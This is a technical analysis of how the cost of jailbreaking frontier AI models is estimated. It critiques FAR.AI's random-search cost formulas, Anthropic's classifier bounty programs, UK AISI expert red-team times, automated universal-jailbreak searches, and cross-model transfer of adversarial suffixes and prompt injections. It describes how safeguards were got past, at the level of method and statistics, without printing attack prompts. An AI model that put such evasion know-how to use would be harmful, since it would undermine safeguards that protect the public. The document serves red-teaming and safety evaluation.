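Most of the random jailbreaks were universal in a single domain, while many of the expert's jailbreaks covered three or more. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave recalls that the broadest one covered four. He adds that the domains are meant to correspond to different kinds of attackers. Someone who writes ransomware has little use for a jailbreak that also works for explosives, so covering many domains matters most if attackers share the jailbreak.

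Biology was the best-protected domain on the two weaker models. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either. When the biology requests were sent without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 blocked more than 80% of them before the model wrote anything, and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 97%. Neither blocked any explosives or cyber requests this way. Gleave says this is because developers started with biology, and because harmful and legitimate requests are easier to tell apart there than in chemistry.

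FAR.AI also uses these attacks in a pass-or-fail test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model passes if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on publicly described defenses that other developers already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have added. Passing does not show that a model is secure. The test doesn't require a cost estimate, so the problems with the dollar figures don't affect it.

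### The average spend per jailbreak

FAR.AI calculates two prices from the random search. The simpler one is the average spend, which is the cost of testing the random pool divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It is $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so testing the whole pool cost about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, also gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone. The cost for a single domain can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in the overall figure and once in each of the three domain figures. If FAR.AI spent about the same on each domain, $24 implies that about 30 of the 63 jailbreaks were universal in cyber.

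The average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain was $58, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology. The results therefore don't support the launch post's description of $58 as enough to develop an attack that works in every domain tested.

### The price for an attacker who needs only one

The second price is an estimate for an attacker who tests candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than four. If a candidate passes, the attacker runs a longer test to check whether it is universal.

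| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two prices can rank domains in opposite ways. For Grok 4.5, cyber is the weakest domain by average spend, at $24, but at $206 it has the highest of the four exact estimates in the table. The formula behind the table is

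cost = price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried before success × near-duplicate correction

The price per attempt is calculated from the tokens used and the developer's listed prices. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts on the random pool, so FAR.AI's total spending works out to an average of at most nine cents per attempt on Grok 4.5 and at most 13 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula leaves out the costs of labor, judging the answers, and replacing closed accounts.

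The number of samples per candidate depends on how many candidates survive the first eight requests. The longer test brings the total to 103, so

samples per candidate = 8 + share that survive × 95

If 7% of candidates survive the first step, the attacker uses about 15 samples per candidate on average. An attacker who skips that step and gives every candidate the full test uses 103.

Timm and colleagues chose 103 samples because that is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The intended error rates are 5% for accepting the weaker attack and 20% for rejecting the stronger one. But a candidate passes under their formula with 78 successes out of 103, while a 5% error rate would require about 85. An attack that works exactly 75% of the time would therefore pass almost half the time. A separate discount for borderline candidates reduces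 that chance to a little over a third.

The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the expected number that would pass both steps. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass, the attacker tries about 50 before finding one.

The last factor raises the cost if the successful candidates resemble each other. The overlap between two candidates is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the pair, leaving out any that every candidate contains. For n equally reliable candidates with an average overlap of r, the correction works out as

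1 + (n − 1) × r

With 20 successful candidates and an average overlap of 5%, the correction is 1.95. If each attempt costs eight cents and 7% of candidates survive the first step, the attacker's expected cost is

$0.08 × 14.65 × 50 × 1.95 ≈ $114

Without the first step, it would be about $800.

### Why the near-duplicate correction is doubtful

A random search takes just as long to find a working jailbreak when the working ones are similar as when they are different. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tests them in random order will find the first after about 50 tries in either case. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. This is true for the developer, who may be able to block all ten variations with one fix.

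The correction also makes very weak models look stronger than they are. The table assumes a pool of 1,000 candidates and an average overlap of 20%.

| Candidates that work | Tried before success, without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 280 |
| 100 | 10 | 208 |

Going from ten working candidates to 100 makes the search ten times shorter, but the corrected estimate falls by only a quarter.

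This probably explains much of the reversal for Grok 4.5 in cyber, where jailbreaks were plentiful. Candidates that worked only partly also added to the estimate. FAR.AI's figures with and without the first step imply that about 15% of candidates passed it in cyber, compared with 7% in chemistry. The attacker therefore uses about 22 samples per candidate in cyber and 15 in chemistry. The average spend is probably the better guide to the cost of a random search, because the corrected figure also depends on how easily the developer could fix the problem.

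### When the search finds nothing

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues then use the rule of three to calculate a censored estimate. If N independent tests all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because at that rate N failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − 3/N)^N ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

With 1,000 failed candidates, the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 candidates on average. Up to 300,000 of every 100 million combinations could still be jailbreaks.

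Using the rule of three, Timm and colleagues put a lower bound of $14,200, at 95% confidence, on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak if one exists. They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, but a lucky attacker can pay less, as with the cipher costs above. If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one with a tenth of the average budget.

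The larger problem is that the table's bound of $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 doesn't match the cost of the search. Because the formula replaces the number of successes with three, the bound is a third of the cost of testing the whole pool. The table's figure therefore implies that the search cost about $42,600 for biology alone, but FAR.AI's random search cost about $3,700 for all five domains together. At nine cents per attempt, eight samples per candidate and 334 candidates, the formula gives about $240. For biology on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gives about $350.

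The $14,200 figure fits an attacker who runs the full 103-sample test on every candidate at 41 cents per attempt. An attacker who discards weak candidates early would pay far less at that price. The next table compares the formula with the published bounds for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that no candidate passes the first step.

| Samples in the first step | Bound from the formula | Published bound |
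|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | $13,900 |
| 8 | $1,100 | $14,200 |
| 30 | $4,100 | $14,200 |
| No first step, 103 for every candidate | $14,200 | $14,200 |

The published bounds barely change with the size of the first step. The formula would give that result only if nearly every candidate reached the full test, but on these two models hardly any can have reached it. The bound is also the same for all four models, although their prices per attempt differ. FAR.AI seems to have used one reference price and assumed that early screening saves nothing.

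A lower bound of about $1,100 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more consistent with the method, but it depends on the figure of 41 cents per attempt. At Fable 5.2's prices, 41 cents would buy about 10,000 output tokens, which is a lot for a model that mostly refuses. It is safer to state the bound as an average of at least about 2,700 attempts, based on eight attempts for each of 334 candidates.

The ranking stays the same, since $1,100 is still more than the highest exact estimate in the table, $581. But FAR.AI rates safeguards as "Strong" only above $5,000, and a lower bound of $1,100 doesn't show that the cost is that high. The headline claim that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold also depends on the $14,200 figure. With $1,100, the difference from Grok 4.5's $58 is at least 19-fold.

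Closed accounts could raise the cost again. If the filters flagged all 2,700 attempts, and each flag cost the attacker $1 as in the earlier invented example, the total would be about $3,800.

### Which attacks the bound covers

The bound applies to random combinations of these 67 building blocks, tested in this way, on the models as they were in July 2026. It does not cover dynamic attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because searching against a live model is expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective on the most robust models.

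FAR.AI's search did not cover dynamic attacks, the kind that worked best in AI4I's test of Fable 5, described earlier. Those attacks worked on individual requests, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak. Franco (2026) counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three judge models agreed.

Experts working by hand have also broken models that automated searches failed to break. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. According to the interview notes, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

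The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For anyone else, Timm and colleagues regard them as a measure of relative difficulty, not an absolute price. The formula leaves out the skilled work of collecting the building blocks, writing the software and gaining the red-teamer's experience. Once done, that work can be reused against every new model.

Some tests of newer models don't give a cost. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. For Gemini 4 Neon, which it added in November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. These rates cannot be converted into the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether one attack accounts for many of the successes.

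### Why a stricter threshold lowers the estimate

When Timm and colleagues raised the threshold for a "universal" attack from working on 60% of requests to working on 90%, the estimated cost fell, even though an attack that meets the higher threshold should be harder to find.

This happens because the confirmation test always has to distinguish the threshold from a rate ten percentage points higher, which takes fewer samples when both rates are near 100%.

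| Threshold | Rate to distinguish it from | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 142 |
| 75% | 85% | 103 |
| 80% | 90% | 83 |
| 90% | 100% | 25 |

A stricter threshold should raise the cost because fewer candidates pass it, but in FAR.AI's data the saving on samples outweighed this. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean better jailbreaks are cheaper to find. Prices from two studies are comparable only if both used the same threshold and the same confirmation test.

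Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings. The first step made the most difference. The table gives the median cost across the five domains.

| Samples in the first step | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (the setting used) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

A few samples are enough to eliminate most bad candidates, so a longer first step wastes money. Discarding candidates more strictly also lowered the cost, up to a point. Narrowing the margin in the confirmation test from ten points to five raised the number of samples to 441, while widening it to 20 points reduced the number to 21, and the cost changed roughly in proportion. The discount for borderline candidates had almost no effect.

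Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break at every setting, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues conclude that the ranking is reliable but the dollar amounts are not, and the evidence supports this. But every variation used the same candidates, random search and evaluators, so the analysis can't show how a better attacker would change the prices, which is the largest uncertainty for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

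### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded in WIRED's *It's Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity.

The objection is partly valid because FAR.AI's evaluators check whether an answer is detailed and relevant, but not whether it is correct or how much it would help an attacker. A jailbreak that produces detailed but wrong instructions counts the same as one that produces accurate ones. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to assess it in future editions.

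How much jailbreaking reduces a model's accuracy is disputed. Gleave cites one study in which it cut accuracy on math questions by up to 92%, and a more recent one that found almost no loss in newer models. If the newer result holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, inaccurate answers would offer little protection against misuse. A jailbreak's severity would still depend on the kind of help the model gives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

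## Using red-team hours and bug bounties as evidence of cost

FAR.AI's search tested fixed combinations of known techniques, but a skilled person can invent new ones. Developers therefore also cite red-team hours, the time human testers spent trying to break the safeguards, and bug bounties, the rewards they offer for a working attack. Both come closer than a random search to what a capable attacker would do. But total hours measure how much searching took place, and converting them into the cost of an attack requires assumptions that often don't hold in the published tests.

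### Three tests of Anthropic's filters

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty program for a prototype that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of 800 applicants, 405 received invitations and 183 actively took part. Testers were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got all ten answered. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained such a technique, although an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

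The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks everything would never be broken, so a record of resisting jailbreaks means little without the refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into short periods, counted each period in which a tester was active, and calibrated the result against the testers' own reports. Their estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that it may be too high.

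In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind these filters, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four attacks universal and another borderline, because its inventor had to feed in parts of the last answer.

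Two conditions made this test easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in a product it could have investigated people who kept triggering the filters and updated them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version built for everyday use, which refused 0.05% of production traffic. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, testers found no universal jailbreak and one "high-risk" attack, meaning one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

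### What one find in 3,700 hours implies

One find in 3,700 hours doesn't mean that the next will take another 3,700. If every hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a find, the number of finds follows a Poisson distribution. When testers can expect λ finds on average, they find nothing with probability e^(−λ) and exactly one with probability λ × e^(−λ). The exact 95% interval leaves out values of λ that would make a result as low as one, or as high as one, less than 2.5% likely. Its two ends come from

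at least one find: 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.0253

at most one find: e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing 3,700 hours by these values puts the true average between about 660 and 146,000 hours per find. The result also depends heavily on which of the four successful attacks count as finds.

| Attacks counted | Finds | Hours per find | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal only | 1 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
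| Universal and borderline | 2 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Every attack that got all eight answers | 4 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 |

Anthropic's decision about a single borderline attack changes the upper end of the interval almost tenfold.

When testers find nothing, the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average number of hours per find. If they find nothing in 3,000 hours, the average is at least 1,000 hours per find, with 95% confidence. Anthropic states that testers attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which supports a bound of about this size. For the production filters, the bound is only about 580 hours, because testers spent 1,736 hours on them.

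Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by queries per find, which adjusts for differences in the amount of testing. They count an attack as universal if it gets the model to answer all eight questions. The lower bounds in the last column of the table use the rule of three.

| System, oldest first | Queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Queries per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
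| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 174,000 |
| Single improved filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 226,000 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | >190,000 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | >66,000 |

These counts are too small to show that universal jailbreaks became harder to find. If the production system were as weak as the previous generation, testers would have found an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would have found none about a third of the time. High-risk attacks provide somewhat better evidence. At the old rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The production system is probably stronger, but the four campaigns also tested systems protecting different models, and Anthropic changed the reward rules and half the questions between campaigns.

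### Why one hour of testing is not worth another

All these calculations assume that hours are interchangeable, but in the public test they clearly weren't. All four successful participants finished on the sixth or seventh day. If every hour had the same chance of success and people worked equally on all seven days, four independent successes would all fall in the last two days less than 1% of the time. People probably succeeded late because they had learned how the filters behaved. The prizes may also have helped, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day. Either way, a second week would probably have produced finds faster than the first, so an average over the whole week overstates the hours needed for the next find.

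Attackers learn as they work, so 100 hours from one person test a system more thoroughly than one hour from each of 100 people. Participants in the public test averaged 11 hours each. In the later campaign against the previous generation of filters, the inventors of the four universal jailbreaks reported an average of 27 hours, and the one universal jailbreak of the single improved filter took 100 hours. The systems differed, but these times suggest that many people in the public test gave up well before they had much chance of success.

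The value of red-team hours as evidence also depends on the red-teamers' skill. Sharma and colleagues recruited university professors and experienced red-teamers alongside motivated newcomers, and the 3,700-hour total counts everyone's hours equally. If nine-tenths of those hours came from people who could never have found a universal jailbreak, only 370 hours were a real test. FAR.AI's comparison of expert and random candidates also suggests that skill matters.

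The testers also had information that an outsider would need extra time to work out. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture. A criminal group, however, may have better tools or more patience than volunteers.

### The finder's hours and everyone's hours

The one high-risk attack on the production system took its inventor 30 hours, while all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. Either figure could be reported as the attacker cost.

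Suppose 50 people each work for 30 hours, and one of them finds a jailbreak. Perhaps all 50 are equally skilled and each had a 2% chance. The finder was then mostly lucky to succeed within 30 hours, and a new attacker of the same skill should expect to spend about 1,500 hours per jailbreak. Or perhaps the finder is an expert who could do it again in 30 hours, and the other 49 had no chance. In both cases, the published record would show one jailbreak, 30 hours of work by the finder and 1,500 hours in total.

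The difference matters most for a capable attacker, who would need 1,500 hours in the first case and 30 in the second. An evaluator can help show which case applies by publishing each tester's hours and findings, without names. The successful testers' own hours are the better estimate if the same few people break one version after another, while the total hours are better if different people succeed each time.

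### The UK institute's times to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids some of these problems by using its own experts and reporting how long they take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system, and more than seven hours on the newer one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

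This roughly 40-fold increase comes from comparing two different kinds of work. The ten-minute attack used a public vulnerability that someone else had spent time finding. For the newer system, the expert had to develop a new attack. If that attack became public and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next expert might need only minutes too.

The time also depends on the kind of harm and on the developer. In December 2025, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. If its developer quoted only the five hours, it would overstate the time needed for those other requests by a factor of about 30. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

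AISI attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable successor therefore won't necessarily take longer to break, particularly if its developer has added no new safeguards.

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The article doesn't identify the model or describe the attack as universal. Still, six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harms other than biological misuse. The difference fits OpenAI's account that it has strengthened its hacking safeguards at every launch since February.

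OpenAI reported its next major improvement as a refusal rate rather than in hours. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. That is a real improvement on those tests, but it can't be compared with AISI's six hours because it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a working attack.

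Each of AISI's times also comes from a small number of attempts, perhaps only one. If a search has the same chance of success in every hour and stops at the first find, a single result of seven hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from about two to 280 hours. On the same assumption, chance alone would produce at least a 40-fold gap between two equally robust models about 5% of the time, and at least a tenfold gap about 18% of the time. So the increase from ten minutes to seven hours is probably real, but a difference between six hours and seven is not evidence that one model is more robust. Experts' times are probably less random than this, because a person who works methodically is unlikely to find an attack by luck in the first few minutes or to miss it for weeks.

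Salaries give a rough conversion into dollars. The New York Times puts the top pay for AISI staff below senior leadership at about $195,000 a year, or about $110 an hour over 1,800 working hours. At that rate, seven hours would cost about $770, 100 hours would cost $11,000, and the 3,700 hours of the public test would have cost about $400,000. These amounts cover only the hours worked and leave out the years an expert has usually spent learning to break a leading model in seven hours.

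### What a bounty shows

In the public test, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to get them with a universal jailbreak. Somebody claimed the $20,000, so by Schechter's rule for claimed rewards, a universal jailbreak cost at most about $20,000 to buy. The winners' working time may have been worth more or less than that, and Anthropic doesn't report how many hours they needed.

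An unclaimed bounty might seem to show that an attack costs more than the reward. For a person who works for money, though, the reward has to cover the risk of failure as well:

chance of success × reward > hours needed × value of an hour

For a professional whose time is worth $110 an hour, a 100-hour attempt at the later program's top reward of $35,000 costs $11,000, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 31%. If the professional puts the chance at 20%, it makes sense not to try. The bounty then goes unclaimed, even though an attacker willing to spend five times as long would probably succeed, at a cost of about $55,000.

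Most participants earned far less than a professional would. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first program, or about $20 per estimated hour, and $55,000 in the public test, or $15 an hour. Many people presumably took part out of curiosity or for the reputation. Their effort is still useful evidence, but it shows little about what people would do for much higher pay.

The rules also determine who searches and what they search for. Sharma and colleagues chose participants partly for their ethical judgment, which is sensible but excludes the people the filters are meant to stop. An answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to succeed, so testers had little reason to develop a stronger attack after reaching that level. Many of the best reports succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading, for example with long answers that scored points without being very useful. The total includes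 hours spent this way, even though they hardly test the safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count one report that appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, because they found that a programming error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Excluding the report is fair in a study of the filter, but it would be a mistake in a claim about a deployed product, because an attacker can benefit whichever part fails.

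The clearest evidence against relying on unclaimed rewards comes from the system that runs two filters in sequence. Participants in the bounty program made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak for it. Experts outside the program did find some, with what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort and automated tools. The reward went unclaimed either because the people who could have won it weren't competing or because winning it required tools that participants lacked.

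A bounty offer is even weaker evidence of attack cost. OpenAI announced a public bounty for universal jailbreaks in April 2026, on the day it published the system card for GPT-5.5. F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) takes the offer as a sign that OpenAI thinks such a jailbreak may exist. A company pays little until somebody wins, so the size of the reward shows how much the company is willing to pay for an attack, not how hard the attack is to find.

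### One attack, several true costs

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading filters for about $330 and $210 in queries. These figures exclude months of research and development, and AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the work.

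Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program, which offered rewards of up to $35,000. The cost of breaking the filters was either $330 or more than a hundred times as much, depending on what the attacker already has. The table's figures are based on one researcher at $110 an hour, with "months" taken as three months and "several weeks" as three weeks. They exclude the cost of banned accounts.

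| What the attacker starts with | Work still to do | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| General expertise | Three months of development, then the search | $50,000 |
| The idea and help from its inventors | Three weeks of programming, then the search | $12,000 |
| Working software | The search | $330 |
| The finished jailbreak | None | The price of each request |

All four amounts are correct for the same filters on the same day. A developer could say that developing a universal jailbreak costs more than $10,000, a critic could reply that a search costs $330, and both would be correct. AISI withheld the attack code and some details of the method, so most outsiders still face the cost in the first row of the table. If someone published working software, the cost for everyone who could run it would drop from about $50,000 to $330.

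## Testing whether an attack works on other requests and other models

AISI's $330 search would have been worth much less to an attacker if the jailbreak it found had worked on only one request. Before an attack circulates, an evaluator can measure how many other requests and models it works on.

### Separating development requests from test requests

An attacker who adjusts a jailbreak until it works on a list of requests may end up with one that works well only on that list. Simply picking the best of many variants can cause this. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 variants on the same 20 requests, and every variant has a 50% chance of working on any request. There is a 72% chance that at least one variant works on 17 or more of the 20, a success rate of at least 85%, even though it would work on only about half of new requests.

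To avoid this, the evaluator splits the requests before searching for an attack, develops the attack on one part, fixes its wording, and then tests it on the other part. If the evaluator changes the attack after seeing the result on the second part, the next test needs new requests. Anthropic's public test in 2025 had no such split, because participants refined their techniques on the same eight questions that decided the prize. A winning technique worked on those eight questions, but a separate test would be needed to find out whether it works on others.

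Testing an attack on new topics does not necessarily make the test harder. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suffixes, which are short strings of nonsense text added to the end of a request. For each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Which request and which suffix they used mattered far more. Many different suffixes worked on some requests, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A test set therefore needs many requests, including some on which other attacks have failed.

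### How the threshold decides which attacks are universal

Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks ten times each on 100 new requests. The table shows how many requests gave each number of successes.

| Successes in ten tries | Attack P | Attack Q | Attack R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 requests | 40 requests | 55 requests |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

If one success in ten tries is enough, P works on 80% of the requests, Q on 60% and R on 45%. P and Q are both universal jailbreaks if the threshold is 50% of requests, but only P is if the threshold is 75%.

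But Q succeeds on 60% of single tries and P on only 32%. An attacker who tries each request once needs 1.7 tries per answer with Q and 3.1 with P, so the 75% threshold excludes the attack that needs fewer tries. The ranking also depends on what counts as working on a request. If at least half the tries have to succeed, Q still works on 60% of requests, but P works on only 30% and is no longer universal at either threshold. If evaluators publish the whole table, readers can apply their own definition.

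Scores near a threshold are also uncertain. An attack that works on 54 of 72 requests just meets the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues used, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 64% to 84%.

### Transfer matrices

To measure reuse across models, an evaluator can build a transfer matrix. Each row is a source model, used to develop the attacks, and each column is a target model. Each cell gives the share of the source model's successful attacks that also work, unchanged, on the target. The diagonal shows how often the attacks work again when rerun on the source model. Without it, a reader can't tell whether attacks failed on a target because they don't transfer or because they were unreliable even on the source.

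*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) built such a matrix from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on those models and two others. The table shows part of the matrix. The attacks were prompt injections, so the rates may differ for jailbreaks.

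| Source model | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks transferred well from the most robust model to weaker ones and poorly in the other direction. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. On average, another model was also hijacked on 82.5% of the tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5, compared with 39.1% of the tasks where one hijacked DeepSeek-R1.

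However, attacks on a robust model take more attempts to find. Participants succeeded on about one in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and about one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). At the competition's success rates, finding one attack each on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would take about 210 attempts in total. An attacker interested only in those four would gain little by starting with Opus 4.5, but would gain more with each additional target.

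Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus 4.5, so the rates in its row are imprecise. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have raised the transfer rates.

A high transfer rate may mean that the target is weak, so a matrix should also give each target's average over all the attacks. On Gemini 3 Pro, the whole collection succeeded 16% of the time, while the attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time, which suggests that the attacks from Opus 4.5 were stronger.

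### Universal suffixes since 2023

Much of the concern about transfer goes back to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced the gradient attack GCG and used it to search for one suffix that would make a model answer any harmful request. Suffixes developed on open models also worked to a notable degree on closed ones.

Later results were weaker. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that such suffixes did not transfer reliably, especially among models trained on preferences between answers. Even on the model used for the search, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, two of three suffixes still failed on every request used to develop them after 24 hours of searching. In the 2026 test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, described earlier, transferred suffixes succeeded on at most 15%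 of requests to a model that stood in for a closed one. None of these later tests covers the filtered products of 2026.

Attackers also now have less need to search for attacks using open models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) called transfer from open models a major vulnerability because there was no method for generating universal jailbreaks against large closed models through queries alone. AISI published such a method four months later.

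### From one version to the next

A matrix should list successive versions of a model separately, because a new version may or may not block old attacks. In the competition data, the collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly inflated because participants developed some of the attacks on it, but those made up at most 369 of the 2,679. Even if all of them worked again, the rest succeeded about 36% of the time, so most of the improvement is real.

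*JailMeter* (2026) also found lower success on newer models when it retested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT and four Llama models. Some small models resisted better than large ones only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions, so a failed transfer isn't always evidence of good safeguards. A new version also doesn't necessarily improve in every domain. In the expert tests by Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreaks, unlike Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or higher number in each of the other four domains.

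A jailbreak written for one version of a model can work unchanged on a later one. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek's V3.2 and sent it to V4-Pro without changing it. V4-Pro refused every harmful request without the jailbreak and answered every one with it. Reusing the attack took about 15 minutes. Two new attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. At the $110 an hour used earlier, that comes to about $28 for the old attack and about $80 and $275 for the new ones. This was only one attack, so measuring a transfer rate would require testing a whole set of V3.2 jailbreaks.

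Another researcher tested a single jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies and published the results in September 2026. The researcher started with a prompt written for other research and spent two to three hours getting it to work on one model. It needed no changes for the others. The table shows how often it succeeded on 179 requests about weapons and hacking, with the models' reasoning off or at its minimum.

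| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: 20% |

With reasoning on, the jailbreak's success rate fell to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5 and zero on Kimi K3. The jailbreak still worked almost every time on all the DeepSeek models. Across all runs, it succeeded on 47% of hacking requests and 37% of other requests, so a single average would understate the risk for hacking.

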